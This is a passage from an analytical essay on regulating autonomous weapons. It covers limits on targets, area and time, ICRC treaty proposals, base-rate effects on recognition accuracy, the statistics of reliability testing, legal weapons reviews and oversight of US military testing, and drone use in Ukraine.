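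Armies already use autonomous weapons largely within tight limits. In its position paper, the ICRC (2021) reported that most such weapons are in autonomous mode only for short periods, that many stay in one place, and that armies mostly use them where there are no civilians. It also listed the advantages supporters claim for autonomy: faster targeting, closing an area to the enemy without posting soldiers there, carrying on when communications fail, and operating in large numbers. Tight limits remove some of these advantages, so each limit needs a justification.

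### What each limit gains and costs

*Target type.* A target profile that covers only tanks puts fewer civilians at risk than one that also covers lorries. The officer also doesn't have to predict what each lorry will be doing when the weapon finds it. But the enemy can then move troops and ammunition in ordinary lorries without fearing this weapon. The weapon would be useless against an armed group that has pickup trucks but no tanks.

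*Area.* An officer can know much more about a small area than a large one. Doubling the search radius from 5 to 10 kilometres increases the area from about 79 to 314 square kilometres, leaving roughly four times as many farms and roads to check. But a rocket launcher that fires and drives away may have left a small area before the weapon arrives. The boundary also works only if the weapon can determine its own position, so designers should make it stop when it can no longer do so reliably, even though the army will lose some missions as a result.

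*Duration.* The officer's information goes out of date after launch. Suppose a reconnaissance flight finds no civilian vehicles in the area, but they enter it at random, on average twice an hour. The chance that at least one has entered is 28% after 10 minutes and 86% after an hour. A short time limit therefore makes the officer's assessment much more likely to stay valid. However, armies buy loitering weapons because they can wait. Covering an hour with 10-minute missions takes six launches instead of one, although each launch gives somebody a reason to look at the area again.

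A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a repeated error. If the recognition software mistakes one local model of grain lorry for a tank, it will probably do so every time. The armoured-vehicle weapon can strike only once, but a brigade that launches 40 of them in a morning is launching 40 weapons with the same fault, so the cap should apply to the whole group. An army could release five, check what they hit and then release more. This would work poorly against 60 tanks arriving together, and attacking in large numbers is one of the main reasons for wanting such weapons.

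Any weapon that has not struck by the end of its mission should become harmless. Negotiators of mine treaties distinguish three ways of doing this. Self-destruction blows the weapon up, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation occurs when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The ICRC wants self-deactivation as a backup for weapons that nobody can switch off. The army pays for the extra mechanism and loses weapons it might have recovered, and a weapon that destroys itself over a village can still injure people. The ICRC also warns that such a mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions.

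*Mission settings.* The other limits offer little protection if the weapon can change them. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 therefore asked states to ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. This slows adaptation. If the enemy starts covering its tanks with branches, a weapon that cannot adjust its target profile in flight will keep missing them until people approve a new one. The word "significantly" is also vague. Choosing another route inside the area is surely permitted, but lowering the confidence requirement from 90% to 85% may not be. A clearer rule would let the weapon tighten its limits by itself, for instance by ending a mission early in fog, but not loosen them.

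An officer who can change the limits has good reason to loosen them when losing a battle. Designers can handle this with two sets of limits. The manufacturer and the defence ministry would fix a maximum for each setting, such as 10 kilometres and 30 minutes, which no crew could exceed. The officer would then choose narrower limits for each mission. The permitted types of target probably belong in the first set, because adding one changes what the testers and lawyers approved.

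### What the Red Cross proposes

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, prohibit those designed or used to target people, and regulate the rest. The regulations would restrict targets to military objectives by nature and limit where, for how long, at what scale and in what situations the weapons are used. The ICRC also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene, so the limits would add to supervision rather than replace it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) made the case again in August, with draft wording for two provisions, one on people and one on military objectives by nature.

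The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its scope depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is read, because the ICRC accepts that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable. Users would at least have to know what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains and how the weapon might malfunction where they plan to use it. The ICRC gives weapons that incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. A strict reading of "sufficiently" could exclude most new recognition software, including the armoured-vehicle weapon's, while under a loose reading good trial results might be enough, so a treaty would need to specify which reading applies.

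The ban on targeting people would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording taken from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's draft adds weapons whose target profile otherwise represents a person, which would include a drone that searches for human shapes from a distance.

The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people goes beyond dignity and the difficulty of recognising surrender, which other sections cover. Stop Killer Robots (2025) argued in a statement to the GGE that there is no stable, universal profile of a combatant to put into software. Tanks look similar in most armies, but a fighter may dress like a farmer. The campaign adds that friendly soldiers nearby would also be at risk, which is a military reason for caution. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) had already argued for a prohibition, amid growing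 concern about biased algorithms. The ICRC also fears that weapons built to find people would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and a target profile cannot establish that.

### The bus and the tank

The third proposal addresses the requisitioned lorry, which is a lawful target only while it carries troops. The ICRC's working paper makes the same point with a civilian bus.

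Suppose a crew launches a weapon while the enemy is using a bus to carry troops to the front. By the time the weapon finds the bus, it is carrying civilians again. Even a perfect sensor would still match the bus to the target profile, but striking it would now be unlawful. Tanks don't raise this problem, because they remain military targets whether or not they are carrying troops.

For designers, the rule amounts to a short list of permitted target profiles. The list would include tanks and armoured personnel carriers but not buses, vans, bridges or hotels, even when soldiers are using them. The July 2026 draft of the GGE's report no longer contained such a restriction, and the ICRC asked for its return. The earlier December draft had said "military objects", which the ICRC treats as equivalent to the rule. A designer might read the term more broadly, because a bus full of soldiers could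 be called a military object.

The rule does not prevent an attack on a burnt-out tank, which matches the profile even though destroying it again would offer no military advantage. It also does not address sensor errors, since it deals with objects whose legal status changes. The ICRC's 2021 paper points out that a civilian car or bus might trigger a weapon whose profile is meant for military jeeps or personnel carriers.

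The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present would restrict armies more than the other proposals. In 2021 the ICRC offered this as an example of a possible limit ("such as"), but its more recent legal paper uses the firmer "namely". The high seas away from shipping lanes and a fenced military compound would qualify. Countryside with barns and tractors would not, so the rule would keep the armoured-vehicle weapon out of most of the places where an army would want to stop armoured vehicles. The rule was not one of the two provisions that the ICRC drafted in August 2026, and states would probably be less willing to accept it.

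### Crews in vehicles and soldiers on foot

Critics of the proposals object that vehicles contain people, so a ban on targeting people would protect a rifleman but not a tank's crew. The ICRC says the ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people but are most acute when people are the targets. In 2018 it suggested that these concerns might also justify limits on weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life.

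The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people is easier to defend on legal grounds than on moral ones. A tank usually remains a military objective whoever is driving it, while a soldier on foot gains protection once he is too badly wounded to fight. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines makes the same distinction. A soldier on a motorcycle is one of the harder cases, because a target profile for him probably represents the rider as much as the machine. Motorcycles also aren't military by nature, and a designer who wanted to follow the ICRC's proposals should leave them out.

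Defenders also need to stop infantry. If their weapons threaten only vehicles, an attacker can send soldiers forward on foot in small groups. A country with few troops and a long border may also want weapons that hold ground without an operator for each one. This worry has already weakened the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it, citing the threat from Russia.

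Under the ICRC's proposal, as its supporters can point out, defenders would keep artillery, machine guns, remotely piloted drones and mines that a soldier sets off by command. But all of these need people, and drones often need a working link as well. A defender under heavy attack may have neither. The objection to the ban is strongest for a closed strip of ground that every civilian has left. Even there, a weapon would have to spare anyone wounded or surrendering and recognise the defender's own returning patrols. A government that supports the ban could reasonably decide that these problems outweigh the benefit, but it should admit that it is giving up something useful.

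The ICRC says in *Autonomous weapons* that its proposals are in line with current military practice. That made them look easy to adopt in 2021, when it knew of no autonomous weapons other than mines in use against people. The argument weakens each time an army uses autonomous weapons over wider areas or against more kinds of target. The proposals then require armies to give up weapons they have already paid for.

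### Why accuracy depends on the place

In the earlier example, the armoured-vehicle weapon made more mistaken matches where there was more civilian traffic. Better recognition software does not remove this effect. Even if the weapon detected 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flagged only 1% of civilian ones, more civilian traffic would still lead to more mistaken matches.

Half of the 10,000 vehicles on a road near the front might be military. If the software flags 4,750 of these and 50 of the civilian vehicles, about 99% of its 4,800 matches are correct. On a road where only 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, the same software would flag 95 of the military vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only about 49% of its 194 matches would be correct, so a match would be slightly more likely to be a civilian vehicle than a military one.

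In general, if p is the share of vehicles that are military, d the share of military vehicles that the software detects and f the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

share of matches that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| Military share of the traffic | Matches that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

The software is equally good in every row. Statisticians call p the base rate, and people often neglect it because the software's figures seem sufficient on their own.

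Better software would help, but to be right 99% of the time on the second road, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 10,000, roughly a hundred times fewer than it does now. Keeping the weapon on the first road achieves the same result with the software the army already has, which is the best argument for limits on place. For the same reason, nobody can judge a weapon's accuracy without knowing where an army will use it. A contract that requires "99% accuracy" without describing the traffic does not specify how often the weapon will hit the wrong thing.

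The base rate can also change during a battle. Suppose an area holds 20 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles. The software flags 19 of the tanks and 5 of the civilian vehicles, so 79% of its matches are right. Artillery then destroys 15 of those 19 tanks. The remaining matches are 4 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles, so only 44% are right. As an army destroys more of its targets, a weapon that was acceptable in the morning may become unacceptable by the afternoon. Time limits help with this too, because they require somebody to estimate the traffic again before the next launch.

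Officers seldom know precisely how much of the traffic is military, so they should set the limits for the worst plausible figure. The calculation also leaves out the danger to civilians beside a correctly identified tank.

### Have design standards in treaties worked?

States have written design limits for weapons into law before, with the most exact figures in the CCW's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996. Anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 10% may fail to do so. Each must also have a backup self-deactivating feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Armies may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these features, but only in areas that they mark, fence and monitor, so for hand-laid mines they can limit either how long the mine works or who can reach it.

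Engineers can design weapons to meet figures like these. A similar clause for the armoured-vehicle weapon might require that no more than one weapon in 1,000 can still attack one minute after its mission ends. The ICRC has already borrowed from the protocol. It wants autonomous weapons to have a backup similar to the one the protocol requires for scattered anti-vehicle mines.

The mine standards achieved only part of what their supporters wanted. States could postpone meeting them for up to nine years, and the protocol provides for no inspections. Clearance teams also cannot see from outside whether a mine's battery is dead, so they have to treat the mine as live. Most states soon decided that such rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned the mines in 1997. According to the ICRC, the number of mine victims has since fallen greatly. But China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the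 United States accepted the amended protocol and never joined the ban. For them the design standard was the strongest rule available. This matters for talks on autonomous weapons, which include several of the same governments.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but Article 2 exempts a few that meet strict criteria. To be exempt, a weapon's submunitions must each weigh more than four kilograms, in addition to meeting the cap of nine submunitions and the rules on targeting and electronics described earlier.

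These criteria do not include a permitted failure rate. Some governments had wanted one, but field evidence made such a limit hard to trust. A 2007 study for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and unexploded weapons, estimated that about one in ten Israeli M85 submunitions had failed in Lebanon, compared with about 1% in tests, even though they had self-destruct mechanisms. The treaty instead relies on features that an inspector can count or weigh. A weapon with nine heavy submunitions can leave no more than nine unexploded, even if all its electronics fail.

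Some of the weapons the exemption allows are autonomous. Certain artillery shells release two submunitions that look for an armoured vehicle as they fall, and the ICRC counts these sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons. Each submunition searches a small area for seconds and can strike once. Legal commentators also read "target object" as referring to vehicles and equipment rather than people. More than a hundred states have therefore already accepted, in a treaty on another subject, that a weapon may find its own target under tight limits on type, area, time and number.

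Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed their declared stockpiles, but the convention has had much less effect on the armies most likely to use these weapons. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined, and Lithuania left in 2025. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Good technical criteria make it easy to tell which weapons comply, but a government may still refuse to give up the others.

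The precedent that campaigners like best is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. The ban depends on what the weapon was designed to do and sets no limit on power or wavelength, so lasers for measuring distance or disabling sensors remain lawful even if they sometimes blind somebody. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* attributes the ban's success to states agreeing on it before the use of such lasers became widespread.

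Blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war, so the ban seems to have held. It is harder to say how much the timing contributed. The ICRC is an advocate on this issue, and armies may have given up blinding lasers easily because they had other ways to put soldiers out of action. By contrast, armies already use some autonomous weapons, and defenders of these weapons see real advantages in them. A ban on those that target people would still come fairly early, before most armies have any, but they are closer to landmines than to blinding lasers in military usefulness.

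## How reliable must the weapon be, and can testing show it?

Limits on targets, place and time protect people only if the weapon stays within them. A 20-minute limit does nothing if the weapon's clock stops, and a target profile for tanks doesn't protect a farmer whose tractor matches it. Somebody has to measure how often the weapon fails, decide what failure rate is acceptable, and check again whenever the weapon or the conditions of the war change.

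### Reliable, predictable and explainable

Reliability, predictability and explainability are separate properties. A weapon can reliably meet its specification even if its users cannot predict its behavior and engineers cannot explain it. Some hypothetical variants of the armoured-vehicle weapon have only one of the three properties.

| The weapon is only | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reliable | It destroys an armoured vehicle on 99 missions in 100, as the contract requires. Nobody can foresee which vehicle it will choose, or say afterwards why it chose that one |
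| Predictable | It fails on a third of its missions in hard frost. Crews know this and plan around it, but engineers can't find the cause |
| Explainable | Forty weapons divide up targets by a few simple rules. Engineers can reconstruct every choice from the logs, but nobody can foresee the pattern, and several weapons often hit the same tank while others escape |

A weapon can be reliable in this narrow sense and still misidentify its target. The Patriot software was applying its criteria as written when it classified a British Tornado jet as a missile.

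A single reliability figure can also combine harmless failures with deadly ones. A weapon that fails on 2% of its missions may be falling into empty fields, or it may be hitting ambulances. A useful contract would set separate limits for missing a tank, striking the wrong thing and failing to stop when ordered.

Explainability matters most when testers want to draw conclusions beyond the trials they ran. Devitt describes a soldier who correctly identifies a man as a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. The soldier is right only by luck, since the charity also helps fighters. Recognition software can also be right for a bad reason. If every tank in the trials stood on mud and every tractor on grass, software that had only learned to recognise mud would get a perfect score. Engineers would not trust that score if they knew the software was relying on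 the mud.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the weapon encounters a civilian vehicle in each of n trials and never attacks one. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

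p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of that length without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean trials | Failure rate the army can rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | Above about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Above about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above about 1 in 10,000 |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, the same claim requires about 4,740 trials in total. The weapon's true failure rate may be much lower than 1 in 1,000, but these trials can't show that.

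Most of these trials don't have to use up a weapon, because engineers can fly the sensors and software without a warhead and record what the weapon would have attacked. A smaller number of live shots can then test the final dive and the fuse. The army must also specify whether a failure rate is per civilian vehicle or per mission. A weapon that wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it passes, and passes 50 on each mission, would wrongly attack at least one on about 5% of its missions.

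Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 300 passes over each of ten models of tractor. If the software mistakes a model for a tank, it will probably do so on most passes, so the later passes add little. The testers still won't know much about how the software handles other models. If they count each model as one trial, ten clean results still leave open the possibility that the weapon mistakes 26% of all tractor models for tanks.

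### When the war differs from the trials

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the army tested the weapon in clear weather, where its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but it fails 1 time in 20 in fog, where nobody tested it. If a tenth of its encounters take place in fog, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 170, roughly six times the clear-weather rate. New terrain, or a region where farmers drive different machines, can also raise the failure rate.

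Testing is even harder because an enemy can choose the conditions the weapon faces. A disguise that reliably fools the software might turn up by chance in only one scene in 100,000, so 3,000 random trials would have about a 3% chance of including it even once. An enemy who discovered it could put it on every vehicle the next morning, and the software would then fail routinely.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires enough testing to provide confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can meet that requirement only by having a separate team try to deceive the weapon. The team's findings are useful, but the 3/n formula doesn't apply to them because a deliberate search for weaknesses is not a random sample. If the team finds nothing, the weapon may be robust,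 or the team may have lacked imagination.

Even a correct result can be misleading when someone is using deception. In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building when her data feed warns of civilians in front of it. An enemy has replaced the feed with a false one, but by coincidence there really are civilians in front of the building. She is right to hold her fire, and a tester who scored only the outcome would record a success. Yet the feed would have shown the same civilians if the street had been empty. A tester would discover this by changing one fact at a time, as in the tests of tracking.

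After a software update, testers have to examine the new version before it flies, because the 3,000 trials were of the old one. Some of the evidence from those trials carries over if engineers have changed only the map display, but much less does if they have retrained the recognition software, since retraining can alter its response to any image. Even compressing the software can matter, as it did for the small language models that Li and colleagues tested.

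Engineers should replay old sensor recordings through each new version, since doing so is cheap. But a supplier who keeps adjusting the software until it passes will eventually pass by luck. Suppose the supplier submits 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and each goes through 3,000 fresh trials. Any one version has about a 5% chance of having no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is 64%. The army should therefore count failed attempts as well as the final result, and withhold some recordings from the supplier.

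A record of exactly what has changed also helps testers work out which of their earlier results still apply. Pentagon software rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

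### Simulation, staged fielding and frozen software

Few armies will run thousands of test flights for every version of a weapon, so they will be tempted to rely on simulation. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, recommended that Pentagon policy require early involvement by testers and repeated testing, including with digital twins, which are detailed software models of a physical system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

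Campaigners are more sceptical. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can give only "indications" of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and cannot reliably test more complex ones. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. The warning is sound, but determinism may not be the main issue. Trained recognition software is often deterministic, and testers can still misjudge it if the simulated tractors don't look enough like real ones.

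Suppose the weapon passes a million simulated encounters. The 3/n formula bounds its failure rate at 3 in a million, but only in simulation. To check the simulator, testers recreate 200 real encounters in it, and the weapon behaves each time as it did in reality. By the same formula, the simulator could still be wrong about as many as 1.5% of real encounters, so the million runs can't by themselves show a real failure rate much below 1.5%. Their main use is to find failures, which testers can then try to reproduce with real vehicles.

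The remaining uncertainty is a good reason to field the weapon in stages. An army could begin with simulation, then fly the weapon without a warhead, then fire live shots on a range. It could first use the weapon in combat where a mistake would hurt nobody, such as over an evacuated strip of ground, and extend the permitted area only as results came in.

A reliability limit works only if the army keeps checking the weapon against it after fielding. The Department of Defense directive requires monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the surroundings calls for more tests. The army should decide in advance which results would make it stop using the weapon. For example, suppose it accepts at most 1 wrongful strike in 1,000, and the weapon makes 4 in its first 500. A weapon that met the limit would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of making that many or more, so the army should ground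 it without waiting for the thousandth strike. But it is difficult to learn what the weapon hit. If investigators examine only strikes with good video, they may miss the ones in smoke and fog, where errors are more likely.

This also supports a ban on the weapon learning while in use. If it adjusts its recognition software over the battlefield, the system that strikes is no longer the one that passed the trials. Under a ban, the weapon could still record what it encountered, and engineers could retrain the software at base, test the new version and then release it. However, the weapon would adapt more slowly to new camouflage.

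### What a weapons review adds

A weapons review is separate from testing and determines whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state to conduct one when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. A member state that buys a weapon abroad must therefore review it even if the seller has already done so. Reviewers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects.

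More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but in published counts usually only about 10 to 20 have had a known review procedure. The true number may be higher, because the Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or even announce that they conduct them. It also does not prescribe a review method. The United States never joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Much of the legal review of an autonomous weapon depends on test data. A lawyer can't tell whether users can direct the weapon at military objectives without knowing how often it strikes something else in the places where the army plans to use it. The location matters because the same software makes more mistaken matches where there is more civilian traffic. Devitt wants to make these reviews more systematic by borrowing from the theory of knowledge. On the traditional account, a soldier knows that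 someone is a civilian if the soldier believes it, has good grounds for believing it, and is right. A reviewer could similarly ask what grounds support each identification the weapon makes, and what happens when some of them are lost. Devitt's example is a drone that normally combines its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only the camera, the grounds may be insufficient and the drone may have to withdraw, so an approval based on all three sources should not cover flights that rely on the camera alone.

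A weapon that changes after approval needs another review, because the lawyers approved a different weapon. The dispute is over how large the change must be. Stop Killer Robots wanted the GGE to remove the word "significant" from its clause on modifications, because it allows permissive readings. Without any qualifier, however, lawyers might have to review even a corrected spelling mistake on a screen. A list of changes that require a review would be better than either wording. The American directive has such a list for deciding when senior officials must approve a weapon again: substantial differences in algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. A weapon can therefore need new approval because the expected countermeasures have changed, even if its software has not.

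Soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon to be reviewed. On 28 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on weapons for stopping drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum sets a 10-day target for legal reviews once the lawyers have the information they need. It also requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay and bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

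This is fairly reasonable for counter-drone weapons, since their targets carry no people and the 10 days do not reduce the testing. The same rules would be riskier for the armoured-vehicle weapon, because an officer in a hurry may see a move from empty hills to farmland as "the same use" when it could be the most important change.

### Who checks the testers?

Test results are more convincing if the people who judge them gain nothing from a pass. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has this role. Congress created the director's office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The office oversees the tests, most of which the armed services run. The directive also makes it responsible for standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions and for the data that programmes collect after fielding.

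In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office, which then had 82 civilians, cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that it did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

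A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but had left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to GAO figures quoted in a letter to Hegseth from critics of the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, so the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. Staff also lost access to the central store of test data for roughly two months. GAO warned that the armed forces might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not trace a faulty weapon to the cuts.

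The office could be especially likely to miss new autonomous weapons. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of the about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes, and GAO reported a concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. The directive requires appropriate testing of autonomous weapons whichever route they take, but someone has to enforce that requirement.

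Outsiders can also check less now. In 2026 the office removed its annual reports from public view, including old ones that had been available for years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because a report that described which disguise fools a weapon would help an enemy. That justifies removing the description, but the office could still publish how often the weapon failed and whether anyone had fixed it. Warren and her co-author also argue that the law requires an unclassified version.

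Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would write testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository is a particularly good idea because near misses are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same faults. The bill would also have the test office ensure that the weapons work as anticipated, though the Pentagon proposed that year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

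Project Agincourt is the Pentagon's programme for expanding autonomous warfare. Its leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. No trial is as realistic as combat, but an army at war can count destroyed tanks far more easily than wrongly struck tractors, so a weapon could be rated highly for combat performance while making many mistakes.

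Britain has put more of its requirements into a single document, JSP 936, the directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. The principles it applies require AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Teams are expected to manage the risks throughout a system's life, and named senior officers are responsible for the use of AI. British defence engineers have also long written safety cases, in which they argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety cases suit autonomous weapons well because they can combine trials, simulations and design limits, and because critics can challenge a specific step in the argument. But a well-written argument can hide weak evidence, and neither the requirement to be "demonstrably" reliable nor the safety case format specifies a failure rate.

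### Better than what?

Someone must still decide what failure rate is acceptable. Arkin's principle of least harm would compare the weapon with soldiers, but this is hard because an exhausted gunner and a rested drone pilot with a good camera may differ more from each other than either does from the weapon. The trials would also be large. If soldiers wrongly strike in 2% of encounters and the weapon in 1%, an army would need to test each in about 2,300 encounters to have a good chance of detecting the difference. I know of no army that has published such a trial.

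Comparing the weapon with existing weapons is more practical, because an army often has to choose between them. It also avoids holding a new weapon to a higher standard than an unguided shell. However, the result depends on which old weapon the army picks, and almost any guided weapon will compare well with a poor enough one. The figures must also come from similar conditions. The M85 submunition failed far more often in Lebanon than in tests, so comparing a new weapon's test results with an old weapon's record in war would unfairly favor the new one.

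An absolute threshold, such as no more than 1 wrongful strike in 1,000, gives engineers a figure to test against. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level is a version of this idea. The American directive also requires officials to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it contains no figures. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the White House has ordered yearly reviews of the directive, at which officials could add some.

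The choice between these standards can decide whether an army uses the weapon. Suppose that, for every 100 tanks stopped in a farming valley, artillery would kill 8 civilians, the autonomous weapon 3 and a remotely piloted drone 1. While the radio link works, the army should use the drone, which is the best alternative. If the enemy jams the link, the army can't use the drone, and the autonomous weapon is better than artillery. But an absolute limit of 2 civilian deaths per 100 tanks that applied only to autonomous weapons would rule it out, and the army might fire the artillery instead.

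The better standard for harm to civilians, then, is probably a comparison with the army's other realistic options in that place, including not attacking. Absolute thresholds make more sense for the functions that keep the weapon under control, such as obeying an abort command, stopping at the boundary and ending the mission on time. A shell has no abort command to compare with, and a commander who relies on an abort command needs to know how often it fails. These functions are also much cheaper to test, since engineers can send 3,000 abort commands to a weapon on a workbench, though they would still have to repeat some tests in flight and under jamming.

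## How do military need, procurement and suppliers shape what is built?

Every safeguard has some military drawback, and an army that is losing a war may decide to do without it. Meeting military need is therefore also a design principle: the force should get what it needs to win, within the law. The legal principle of "military necessity" is narrower. It permits only force that serves a legitimate military purpose and that IHL does not otherwise forbid, so urgency never excuses an unlawful strike. Military need has most influence where the law leaves a choice open, such as whether an operator must approve each strike by the armoured-vehicle weapon.

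### Speed, jamming and too few operators

Some attacks arrive too fast for a person to approve each response. Suppose a ship detects eight missiles 25 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in about 83 seconds, but an officer who needs 15 seconds to approve each interception would take two minutes to approve all eight. The officer can reasonably switch on the defence as a whole, because the missiles have no people aboard and the crew will die if the ship does nothing.

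The Pentagon has extended this argument well beyond missile defence. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, it warns that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. Speed is a much weaker reason for autonomy in the armoured-vehicle weapon. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 330 metres in 30 seconds, so an operator with a working link can usually examine it without losing track of it.

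Jamming is a better reason for autonomy, but it often justifies only letting a drone follow a target its operator has already picked. Suppose the enemy cuts the link to 60 drones, 50 of them after their operators have picked a target. Drones that can keep following those targets would save all 50 attacks, and letting drones choose their own targets would add only the remaining 10. If the enemy could jam from far enough away that operators lost the link before they had seen anything to attack, most of the attacks saved would instead depend on drones choosing their own targets.

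The shortage of operators is the hardest problem to solve without autonomy. A remotely piloted drone occupies a pilot for its whole flight, while one soldier could launch dozens of autonomous weapons. But supervisors soon run out of time to examine requests to strike. An army therefore needs the fewest people when nobody checks strikes, which is also when civilians are in most danger.

### What the war in Ukraine supports

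Ukraine is a good test of these arguments because both armies jam heavily and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. Terminal guidance, which keeps a drone on its operator's chosen target after the control link breaks, has the best evidence behind it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would explain why armies want the feature.

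Drones can also cooperate without choosing whom to attack. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the firm Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. The drones coordinated their flight and timing, while a person decided whether to use force. This coordination eases the shortage of operators, although groups of three are much smaller than the swarms some firms advertise.

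Evidence that drones have chosen their own targets is weaker. In 2023 New Scientist reported a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had attacked some without human oversight, on a small scale. For Russian drones, the main evidence is Ukrainian intelligence's account of the V2U. Saker could gain customers by claiming autonomy, and Ukraine could gain sympathy by accusing Russia of using it, so both accounts are weaker evidence than wreckage and flight data examined by independent engineers.

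Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, so a pilot can steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it won't replace radio everywhere. But a defence ministry that cites jamming as a reason to remove the operator should explain why a cable or terminal guidance would not be enough.

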